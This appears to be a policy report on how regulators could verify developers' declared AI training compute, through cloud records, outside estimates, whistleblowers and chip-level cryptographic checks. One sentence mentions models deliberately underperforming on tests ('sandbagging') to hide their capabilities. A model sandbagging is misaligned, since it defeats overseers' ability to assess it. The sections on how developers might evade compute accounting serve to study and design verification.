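Even a classifier that perfectly separated training from inference wouldn't produce the European total, which excludes some training and includes some inference. In the invoice example, the classifier could label up to 14.0 × 10^24 FLOP as training: 9.0 for pre-training and post-training, 2.0 for recomputation and 3.0 for failed experiments. The guidelines exclude recomputation and failed experiments. They include the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP used to generate private synthetic data, but that is inference and would look much like answering users.

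Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare how they intend to use a large cluster, then using a classifier to look for contradictions. In the false declaration above, the developer might say it used 7.5 million chip-hours to answer users. If the readings showed months of steady training, the cloud provider would have good reason to ask questions, but it still couldn't calculate the model's total.

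### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer rules for computing would require cloud providers to identify their customers and find out who ultimately owns them, much as banks must. The rules would mainly help regulators find undeclared training runs, since a regulator could learn which companies had rented enough chips to train a large model and then ask how they used them.

In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers (Justia, 2024). Under Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

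On 29 January 2024, the department published a proposal covering both duties. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* lists a customer identification programme, requirements for foreign resellers and a section on reporting large training runs. The proposal covered customers with dedicated machines and customers sharing a server, according to EIN Presswire's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers*. It didn't require cloud providers to report American developers, who were supposed to report their own runs under the order.

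Critics objected to the plan to identify every foreign customer, however small. An advisory committee on telecommunications argued that the plan would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and American competitiveness. Heim and colleagues propose checking American customers as well as foreign ones, but only those renting enough compute for the most advanced models.

The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. The training reports lost their basis when Executive Order 14110 ended, but the identity checks also rest on the 2021 order, so the department could still pursue them separately.

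The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security now requires some customer checks for a different purpose, to stop companies in China and certain other countries from renting advanced chips that they aren't allowed to buy. Its interim export rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

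Under this rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many would take more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP.

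Suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers include restricted companies. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a refusal to answer as a warning sign, and Katten adds that the rule then presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, companies may also need to find out about their customers' customers, but existing contracts often don't allow this.

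The rule departs from the bureau's earlier position that renting out computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill that would have given it clearer authority over remote access. That could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

The rule helps verify compute claims indirectly. Its test depends on rented capacity and where a company is headquartered, so a French or Californian developer could rent 50,000 chips for its own models without triggering it. But data centres will have to collect better information about who uses their machines, and another regulator might later ask for that information.

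### When the developer and the cloud provider are connected

An invoice is strong evidence because the company that issued it normally has no stake in what the customer declares. Developers such as Google and Meta run their own data centres, so they have no independent invoice for that compute. Heim and colleagues warn that developers and cloud providers with close financial ties, such as OpenAI and Microsoft or Anthropic and Amazon, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

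They would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing division as to an outside cloud provider, and support those duties with inspections, whistleblower schemes and possibly licences. A regulator would still have records, but they would not come from an independent party, so it would have to check who could have altered them, as with the internal logs in the audit example.

Financial ties between separate companies are less of a problem than common ownership. Each company keeps its own accounts, and a large payment for computing should appear in both sets. A false compute declaration would therefore be harder to keep consistent than it would be within a single company.

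### Work spread over several cloud providers

Heim and colleagues think a developer would struggle to hide a very large run by splitting it among cloud providers, because few companies can supply enough chips. They point out that a run using ten times the compute threshold would need more than ten providers to keep each one's share below the threshold.

That argument is strongest when the threshold is just above the largest existing models, as 10^26 was when they wrote in 2024. It is much weaker for a developer slightly above a threshold, who might need only two cloud providers. The European threshold was well below the largest models in 2024, so more companies can supply enough chips to reach it.

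Training across separate sites has also become easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European legal threshold. But methods that reduce traffic between sites make network data less useful for determining which machines worked together.

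*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that a training run split across cloud providers would be hard to detect unless the providers shared information. Seferis and Fist (2025) argue that detection is possible, but Rahman and Tajdari point out that this requires each provider to recognise training on its own machines.

Cloud providers are competitors, so sharing customer data could expose trade secrets and raise antitrust problems. A regulator could avoid some of these problems by collecting each large customer's compute totals from the providers and adding them up. The regulator would need reliable identity checks to connect accounts with the same owner. Heim and colleagues also want cloud providers to record how fast a customer uses compute, because a high rate can reveal a large project even when one provider supplies only a small share of the total.

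### Confidentiality and jurisdiction

Usage data can be sensitive even when it contains no code. Chip-hours show how much a developer is spending and when it may be preparing a new model, and detailed readings may reveal something about the model itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers keep the details and contact the regulator only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This protects honest customers, but it leaves the decision to report with a company that could lose a major customer by doing so.

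Alternatively, the regulator could request records in selected cases, much as tax authorities choose companies to audit. The cloud provider would have less discretion, and most customers' data would stay with the provider. But the regulator would need legal power over the cloud provider, which Article 91 doesn't give the Commission.

A new European law could only partly fill that gap. According to Erben and colleagues, about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on partners such as the United States. That figure doesn't show what share of the chips used for large training runs is outside Europe.

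Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, in return for some exchange of information between governments. Transatlantic cooperation on data has been difficult. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to get access to data that American companies store in other countries, and the European Court of Justice struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Billing records for a company's cluster contain much less personal data than ordinary users' accounts, which should make an agreement easier.

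### Cloud records as voluntary proof

Because of these legal obstacles, Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary approach. The regulator would encourage developers to ask their cloud providers for usage records as proof of compliance, but the providers wouldn't have to supply them.

Billing and usage data would work well for a developer that wants to show it is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Suppose a start-up rented 2 million H100-hours in total. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, those hours could have produced at most 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the start-up's own runs can't have crossed the threshold. If it used 8-bit numbers, the upper bound would be 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and it would also have to show that utilisation stayed below 70%.

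The cloud provider could send its statement directly to the AI Office, which would make the evidence harder to alter. The statement should cover every account held by the developer's corporate group and, like an audit, include usage from before the official start of training. It would still leave out the compute used to generate purchased synthetic data and to train inherited weights.

A dishonest developer could refuse to take part, or submit records from only some of its cloud providers. The Commission could then use Article 91 to request the developer's copies of its invoices, wherever the data centres are, and check them against the developer's payments, as an auditor would.

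## What can outsiders find out without access?

Outsiders can often estimate a closed model's training compute, but the estimate may be wrong by a factor of 3, 10 or even 31. They can estimate the size of a large data centre more accurately. Neither kind of estimate proves that a particular model crossed a compute threshold, unless the estimate is far above that threshold. But outsiders can make these estimates without the developer's cooperation, so a regulator can use them to decide whose records to request.

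### Estimating a closed model

Epoch AI prefers the architecture-based estimate when it has enough information, because this method doesn't require guessing utilisation. A description of the model's layers can be enough, even without a stated parameter count. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind most of today's language models, Epoch added up the layers and got 210 million parameters, compared with the 213 million reported in the paper that introduced it. Developers of closed models rarely publish layer descriptions.

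Otherwise, researchers start from the hardware. For example, OpenAI wrote that it had trained its image model iGPT-L for about 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an older Nvidia chip). OpenAI didn't give the number format, so Epoch assumed 16 bits, as was usual for a large company in 2020, and a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The paper on MedBERT, a small medical model, reports that one V100 ran for a week but doesn't give the number format. The format an outsider assumes could alone change the compute estimate by a factor of 4.

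Outsiders estimating the training compute of a closed frontier model usually lack several inputs at once. Suppose a company announces a cluster of 100,000 H100s and releases a model some months later. An outsider might assume that the training run used 60,000 to 100,000 of the chips for 60 to 120 days, at 30–50% utilisation, with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. The low estimate, with 16-bit numbers, is 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and the high estimate, with 8-bit numbers, is 1.0 × 10^27, eleven times as much. Each assumption contributes at most a factor of 2, but the factors multiply. Epoch AI has collected training times for 38 frontier models, which can narrow the range for the length of the run.

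Outsiders can also estimate compute from an executive's remark about what a training run cost. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, a $30 million run would have used about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP. But executives who mention a cost rarely explain whether it includes salaries and failed experiments.

Epoch's three grades of uncertainty reflect how much it had to assume. The table sets them beside its other estimates:

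| Basis of the estimate | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Published inputs, or only utilisation assumed | Factor of 3 |
| Another important detail missing | Factor of 10 |
| Hardware and training time guessed from plausible ranges | Factor of 31 |
| Benchmark scores | No general figure |
| Power capacity of a data centre, estimated from outside | Factor of 1.4 |

The first three rows give 90% ranges and the last gives an 80% range, so the data-centre figure is somewhat less certain than it looks beside the others. If an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 31, it must exceed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for its whole range to lie above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

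Many estimates are much closer to the threshold than that. Epoch AI's list of models over 10^25 FLOP includes Metabrain, a model from the oil company Aramco, at 1.1 × 10^25, based on its parameters and training data. Epoch labels this figure "low-precision", so the model could easily be below the threshold. Epoch inferred the compute for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from benchmark scores, and relied on remarks about cost for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

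Few public compute estimates cover the newest models. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok-3 was the first model with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. In July 2026, Epoch still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some closed frontier models of 2026 may have tentative estimates, but Epoch evidently hadn't established a larger total for any of them. A regulator therefore can't count on finding a published figure for this year's models.

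### Finding and sizing a data centre

Outsiders can study data centers more easily than training runs. A cluster big enough for a frontier model gives off so much heat that its cooling equipment is usually visible in satellite images.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find these sites. They start with news, company announcements and other databases, then search satellite images. After the *New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they looked through images of Madison County, found a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana.

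Data centres can look like warehouses or factories from above. To tell them apart, researchers look for rows of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation nearby. They also read permits. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so a company normally needs an air-quality permit for them, and the application gives their number and capacity. Companies often install enough backup power for the whole site, but the largest AI data centres increasingly have less, so generator capacity alone can understate their size.

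To estimate computing capacity from the cooling equipment, the researchers:

1. count the cooling units and their fans, and estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using specifications for hundreds of products;
2. add up the cooling capacity and subtract a share for heat from lighting and power supplies, which leaves the "IT power", meaning the power available to the computing hardware;
3. divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network;
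4. multiply the number of chips by their peak speed.

An H100 needs about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 1.45 kilowatts per chip. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore hold about 69,000 H100s, with a combined peak of 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8-bit precision.

The type of chip matters as much as the power when estimating a site's computing capacity. If nobody has disclosed the type, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner probably had at the time, allowing three months between sale and installation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. With the newer Nvidia chips that xAI uses in Memphis, the same power would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents. An outsider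 who assumed the Huawei site used those Nvidia chips would overestimate its capacity by a factor of about 2.5, even if they knew its exact power.

### When outside estimates proved right or wrong

Epoch has checked several of its site estimates. At a Google building in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. Google's permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

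Misidentifying cooling equipment can make an outsider's estimate too high. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove more heat.

Outside estimates can also correct a company's claims. In January 2026, xAI was promoting Colossus 2, its second large site in Memphis, as the first AI facility to use a gigawatt. Epoch AI objected that the cooling equipment couldn't support that, and 3DTested put the cooling capacity at 350 megawatts. Epoch expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. Its *Colossus 2* (2026) reports about 490 megawatts of IT power in April and 946 in mid-June, so the forecast was only slightly early.

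Satellite images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers at xAI's Colossus 2, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, later stated in a stock-market filing that the first cluster there used about 210 megawatts.

All these checks concern the size of a site. They don't test Epoch's estimates of what a developer did there, which are much harder to confirm because few developers of closed models later publish their compute totals.

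### What a map of clusters leaves out

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a map of large clusters and their owners to help find undeclared runs. Regulators could start with public statements, such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, then require owners to report their clusters and chip sellers to report large sales. Because satellite surveillance and other intelligence gathering are intrusive, Erben and colleagues would reserve them for high-risk companies that regulators suspect of persistent fraud.

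Public maps of AI computing sites are incomplete. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and Epoch has more trouble finding sites below 100 megawatts. Some Amazon buildings that can hold tens of thousands of chips have no obvious external cooling.

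A developer could therefore cross a legal compute threshold at a site well below the size that outsiders can find. A 20-megawatt site, which Epoch would probably miss, could hold about 14,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, those could perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in about three weeks.

Satellite images provide a check on permits and company statements, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using them this way. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, treats satellite images and public information only as supplements to stronger methods.

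### From capacity to use

A cluster at the old US reporting threshold takes about a month to perform 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Today's largest sites take far less time. Colossus 2 had the most computing capacity of any site in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

| Site | Peak speed at 8 bits (FLOP/s) | 10^25 FLOP at 40% | 10^26 FLOP at full speed | 10^26 FLOP at 40% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
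| Cluster at the old US reporting threshold | 1.0 × 10^20 | 2.9 days | 11.6 days | 29 days |
| Huawei Horinger | 1.6 × 10^20 | 1.8 days | 7.2 days | 18 days |
| Colossus 2 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 3.2 hours | 12.6 hours | 32 hours |

The first row uses the threshold speed directly, whatever the number format. With 16-bit numbers, the two real sites would take about twice as long. These times also assume that a developer could use the whole site for one run.

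Outsiders usually can't infer how much compute a company used for one training run from a data center's total capacity. Three companies share the Colossus 2 data center: Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI notes that buildings on one site may not be networked together, and that companies also use these sites for experiments and for serving users.

But a developer would need only a small part of a site this large to cross the European or Californian compute threshold. Using 1% of Colossus 2 for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost seven times the European threshold. Using 2%, it could also cross California's. Outsiders who know that a company used Colossus 2 therefore learn little about whether it trained a model above either threshold.

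Electricity use doesn't show how a data centre's computing power is being used either. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres typically draw an average of 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Even an exact meter reading for the whole site wouldn't distinguish one large training run from many small jobs.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. An outsider who assigned all the research compute to those models would overstate the compute used in their final training runs tenfold. The European count includes some of the compute bought with the remaining $4.5 billion, such as that used to generate private synthetic data, but no outsider can tell how much.

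Outsiders could in principle use a company's computing capacity to rule out that it crossed a threshold, but they would need a complete account of the hardware it owned or rented, and rental agreements are often secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of the capacity that five leading developers use, whoever owns it. The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's own figures for its electrical capacity, which were 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts in successive years. According to the *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI's researchers convert each year's increase into an estimate of chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases resembled Nvidia's overall sales mix.

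A search for undeclared runs has to look beyond these five developers, because Epoch AI thinks they probably use less than half of the world's AI compute combined. Much of the rest may be unrelated to frontier models, but a regulator can't assume that.

A map of clusters will also rule out fewer companies each year if the thresholds stay the same, because more companies will have enough capacity to cross them. According to Epoch AI, the largest single site has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024.

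A regulator enforcing the AI Act can narrow the search by starting with models on the European market, since the Act's duties concern models offered there. It can list the capable ones, remove those whose developers have notified the Commission, and ask which of the remaining developers had access to a large cluster. This wouldn't find a model that a developer uses only internally.

### Inferring compute from performance

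Scaling laws link training compute to performance, so an outsider can read them backwards and estimate compute from benchmark scores.

To estimate a closed model's compute, Epoch's researchers collect models with known compute and results on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute and find the point that matches the closed model's score. They check the fit by leaving out some of the results, and combine the estimate with anything they know about the developer's hardware.

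A simple curve of this kind is:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here s is the score as a fraction, x is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, m is the point where models score 50%, and k describes how steep the curve is. Solving for x gives:

x = m + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

Suppose that m = 25 and k = 2. A model that scores 50% would have used 10^25 FLOP, and one that scores 80% about 4.9 × 10^25. Near the middle, one more percentage point means about 5% more compute. Between 98% and 99%, the same gain means more than twice the compute, so a lucky answer or a few faulty questions can ruin the estimate. Researchers therefore need benchmarks on which even the strongest models score well below 100%, and these become harder to find as models improve.

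The curve also assumes that the closed model turned compute into performance about as efficiently as the models used to draw it. There are several reasons why it may not have:

- Better algorithms or data let a developer reach the same score with less compute. Epoch tries to limit this error by comparing a model with others of similar efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it used only those at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3.
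- A distilled model's scores partly reflect its parent's training, which the European count excludes.
- Heavy post-training can improve a model's reasoning far more than the same compute would in pre-training.
- Some models do better when they spend more computation on each answer. Erben and colleagues leave this computation out of the training total because it happens during use.

All of these make the estimate too high. It can also be too low if a developer trains a large model badly or deliberately makes it underperform on tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

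OpenAI's recent models illustrate both errors. Each of its earlier GPT models was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training to continue this trend. It used less, so an outsider who relied on the trend would have overestimated its pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 was a very large model with disappointing results. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. An outsider who relied on its coding scores would have underestimated its compute.

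Erben and colleagues suggest using performance to spot-check models that developers declare to be clearly below the threshold. That seems about right. If a developer declares 10^24 FLOP and its model performs like those trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a regulator should ask why. The developer may have a good answer, such as distillation, and the regulator can request records that would support it.

The method would probably miss smaller-scale cheating. In the earlier example of a false but consistent declaration, the true figure was only 2.5 times the declared one, and even estimates in Epoch's most reliable grade may be off by a factor of 3.

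High scores can still matter when the compute declaration is true, because the Commission can designate a model based on its capabilities even if its training compute is below the threshold. The Commission doesn't have to reconstruct the training run to do this.

### Tips from insiders

An engineer who worked on a training run may know things that satellite images and benchmarks cannot show, such as which cluster trained the model and whether managers told staff to leave jobs out of the total. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as one of the few verification methods that governments could introduce without new technology. They warn that it is unclear how well these programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large training run involves many people, but a false token count in a declaration might involve only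 two or three.

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors and former employees. They don't have to prove the breach, but they must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it. Erben and colleagues want protection to also work for employees of cloud providers, who may see a large run that the developer never declared.

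The AI Office has a whistleblower tool and a separate Complaint Tool, both with confidentiality measures, as Verdict reported when enforcement began in August 2026. A tip that named the model, the cluster and the dates would be more useful than a general claim that a company used more compute than it said, because the Office could then request specific records.

European whistleblower protections are less help to an engineer in California, where many of the leading developers are based. California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who runs the training cluster may not be covered, and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

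### From suspicion to official action

The AI Act sets up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the Commission's AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The second ground covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

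Each route requires something different:

| Route | Who can use it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower report | People who learned of a breach through their work | Reasonable grounds to believe the information is true, if they want legal protection |
| Complaint under Article 89 | Companies that build on the model | The relevant facts, the rule concerned, and why they think the developer broke it |
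| Qualified alert | Scientific panel | A contact point for the developer, the relevant facts, and reasons for the suspicion |
| Designation of a model that nobody notified | Commission | That the model meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk |

The panel doesn't need to prove that a developer crossed the threshold. For example, it could combine a benchmark-based estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP with evidence that the developer rented a large cluster at the right time. The developer would probably argue that distillation or better algorithms account for the scores, so the panel should also explain why that is unlikely.

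After an alert, the Commission may request documents or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to. The panel can't demand documents from a developer, but it can ask the Commission to request more information if the panel needs it for its work.

Outside estimates may also count at the final stage, when the Commission decides whether to designate a model. Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria, allows the Commission to consider training compute "indicated by a combination of other variables", such as estimated cost, training time or energy use, which outsiders also work with. But a developer could challenge a designation that relied on a range from 9 × 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP for a run whose chips and dates the Commission had assumed. The Commission has the power to request the actual chip-hours and would have little excuse for not doing so first.

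## What could chips and cryptography prove?

Ordinary company logs can't prove that they are complete or unaltered. Two standard cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, could expose alterations. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If a chip hashes its own records and signs the result with a key its owner can't read, the owner can't alter those records unnoticed.

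The owner could still withhold records or use chips that nobody else knows about, so a verifier also needs a way to show that no records or chips are missing.

### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that addresses both problems. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) It assumes a developer that would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply. The scheme works like this:

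1. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model's parameters in the chip's memory. The firmware stores a hash of this snapshot where only it can write, and the developer keeps the snapshot itself. Because the timing is random, the developer can't swap in harmless parameters just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and saved versions of the model. It gives the verifier hashes of the transcript so that it can't rewrite it later.
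3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the transcript of the run it came from. The verifier tests the transcript by repeating parts of the training on a closed cluster that both sides trust, so that no data leaks.
5. Governments track every chip from the factory to its owner, so that a developer can't build up a secret stock. Shavit thought this practical because in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips.

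A snapshot is useful evidence because another run is extremely unlikely to produce the same parameters. It forces the developer to reveal the transcript, including the number of training tokens, which inspectors can't learn from the finished model.

### How many chips to inspect

Suppose 1% of a developer's chips took part in an undeclared run. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being one of them. The chance that 300 chips all miss the run is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so inspecting 300 finds at least one participating chip with about 95% probability. This holds whether the developer owns 30,000 chips or 3 million, but only under several assumptions:

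- The register is complete, and the inspectors choose the sample.
- Every participating chip has a snapshot from the run. Shavit's calculations use an average of one snapshot every ten days, which gives a chip a 95% chance of having at least one after 30 days. The probability of detection then falls from 95% to 94%.
- The snapshot dates from after the run crossed the threshold, since an earlier one doesn't prove a violation. Shavit therefore calculates detection for runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator could compensate by setting the limit for inspections at half the legal threshold.
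- Inspectors notice tampering, and the transcript check exposes false transcripts.

A run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger fleet. In a fleet of 100,000 H100s, 1% is 1,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 290 days at 40% utilisation. In a fleet of a million, the same run would use 0.1% of the chips, so inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips.

Shavit estimated that finding runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90% chance of detection within 30 days. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

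The scheme also has a gap that more inspections wouldn't close. AI chips can run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell this work apart from training. Some chips would therefore be exempt from taking snapshots, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them.

### Signed counts and receipts

A verifier who needs only a compute figure could use chips that count their operations and sign the totals. H100s already have counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as weak evidence against a dishonest owner. Chip makers designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them.

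*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, can already sign a measurement of the software loaded at launch. Someone elsewhere can then check that measurement. The chips also encrypt the connections between GPUs in the same system. The signed measurement proves which software started, but not how many operations followed. To get a compute figure, the verifier would also need trusted software that counts operations.

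*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", a separate small computer that sees all data entering and leaving the chip. The processor could sign a statement that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure.

Adding up the counts from many chips is hard because the same operations can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place.

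*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) solves this with a list that has a separate entry for each chip. A chip sends its list along with its data, and the receiving chip keeps the higher figure for each entry from its own and the incoming list. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes. When a model leaves the cluster, it carries a signed list of the work that could have influenced it.

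A developer could try to avoid this count by stopping a run, exporting the model and bringing it back as "external data". Petrie and Aarne propose logging a hash of everything that enters the cluster. The system would then delay use of the data unless an auditor confirmed where it came from. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP per run and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

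A workload receipt links a count to a particular job. Baker and colleagues call it a workload certificate. Under their proposal, the developer would declare whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the parameters and data are. Protected software on the machine would check the declaration and sign the receipt. The chip would also store the number of receipts it had issued, so a verifier could tell if one was missing.

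### Accounting for the whole cluster

To prove that no undeclared run took place, a developer has to account for everything its chips did, which is called compute accounting. Receipts for training, answering users and other permitted work, together with evidence of idle time, must add up to the whole capacity of the known chips. Petrie and Aarne give an example of the fraud this should prevent: a developer claims to use 80% of a data centre for inference while the whole site trains one model.

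Even a small gap in the accounts can leave room for a large run. The table shows what an unexplained 5% of capacity could do at 40% utilisation:

| Cluster | Speed of the unexplained 5% (FLOP/s) | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 2.0 × 10^18 | 59 days | 585 days |
| Colossus 2, 8-bit | 4.4 × 10^19 | 2.6 days | 26 days |

Over 90 days, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, the receipts would have to account for about 97% of that. Even an unexplained 1% each quarter would add up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP over a year, enough for a run above the European threshold.

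It will be hard to make the accounts this accurate. In one option that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier calculates how many chip-hours each declared job should have taken if the developer ran it efficiently. If the verifier assumes 45% utilisation but an honest developer achieved 40%, the receipts would explain only 89% of the developer's chip-hours, and the developer would seem to be hiding something. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer achieved 45%, the developer could hide a run in the 11% of declared hours that it didn't need.

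Recomputation causes a similar problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The verifier has to allow for the extra work, but a dishonest developer could claim recomputation that never happened. If it claimed to have recalculated every intermediate result but recalculated none, it could hide other work in a quarter of the operations on the receipt.

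Developers could also inflate their accounts by padding their code with unnecessary calculations or declaring the same job twice. Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting code, looking for duplicates and comparing each job's power use with the expected pattern. They think padded code would be the hardest of these tricks to detect.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway outside the chips that would record traffic for later checks that the cluster had run no undeclared work. The design is still schematic, and it leaves open how to check whether the declared work complied with the rules.

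### Repeating part of the training

Shavit's transcript check builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. Like the auditor in the earlier example, the verifier restarts training from a saved version of the model, then checks that the result is close to the next saved version.

Repeating a sample of training stages takes much less compute than repeating the whole run. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) reports an experiment in which a verifier repeated 50 of 1,000 stages, and checking an honest proof took 6.1% of the original training time. If the same share held for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the check would take about 430,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

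Repeating 50 stages works well against widespread fraud. If 100 of the 1,000 stages are false, and repeating a false stage always exposes it, the verifier has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one stage is false, the chance is 5%. A developer could exploit this by joining records from two different runs, which might leave only one suspicious transition.

Verifiers therefore also need tests that take little enough compute to apply to every stage. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) includes checks for unusual changes in the model's error or parameters between saved versions. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier can require random starting parameters and a random order of training data, which makes a fake transcript harder to construct. But a random order doesn't suit reinforcement learning, in which the model generates data as it trains.

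None of these tests makes fraud impossible. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes later research that produced false proofs for much less than the cost of real training, and lists scaling the method to today's large models as unsolved. Shavit's version is even harder to secure because the developer knows the true transcript and might be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the training run.

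### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

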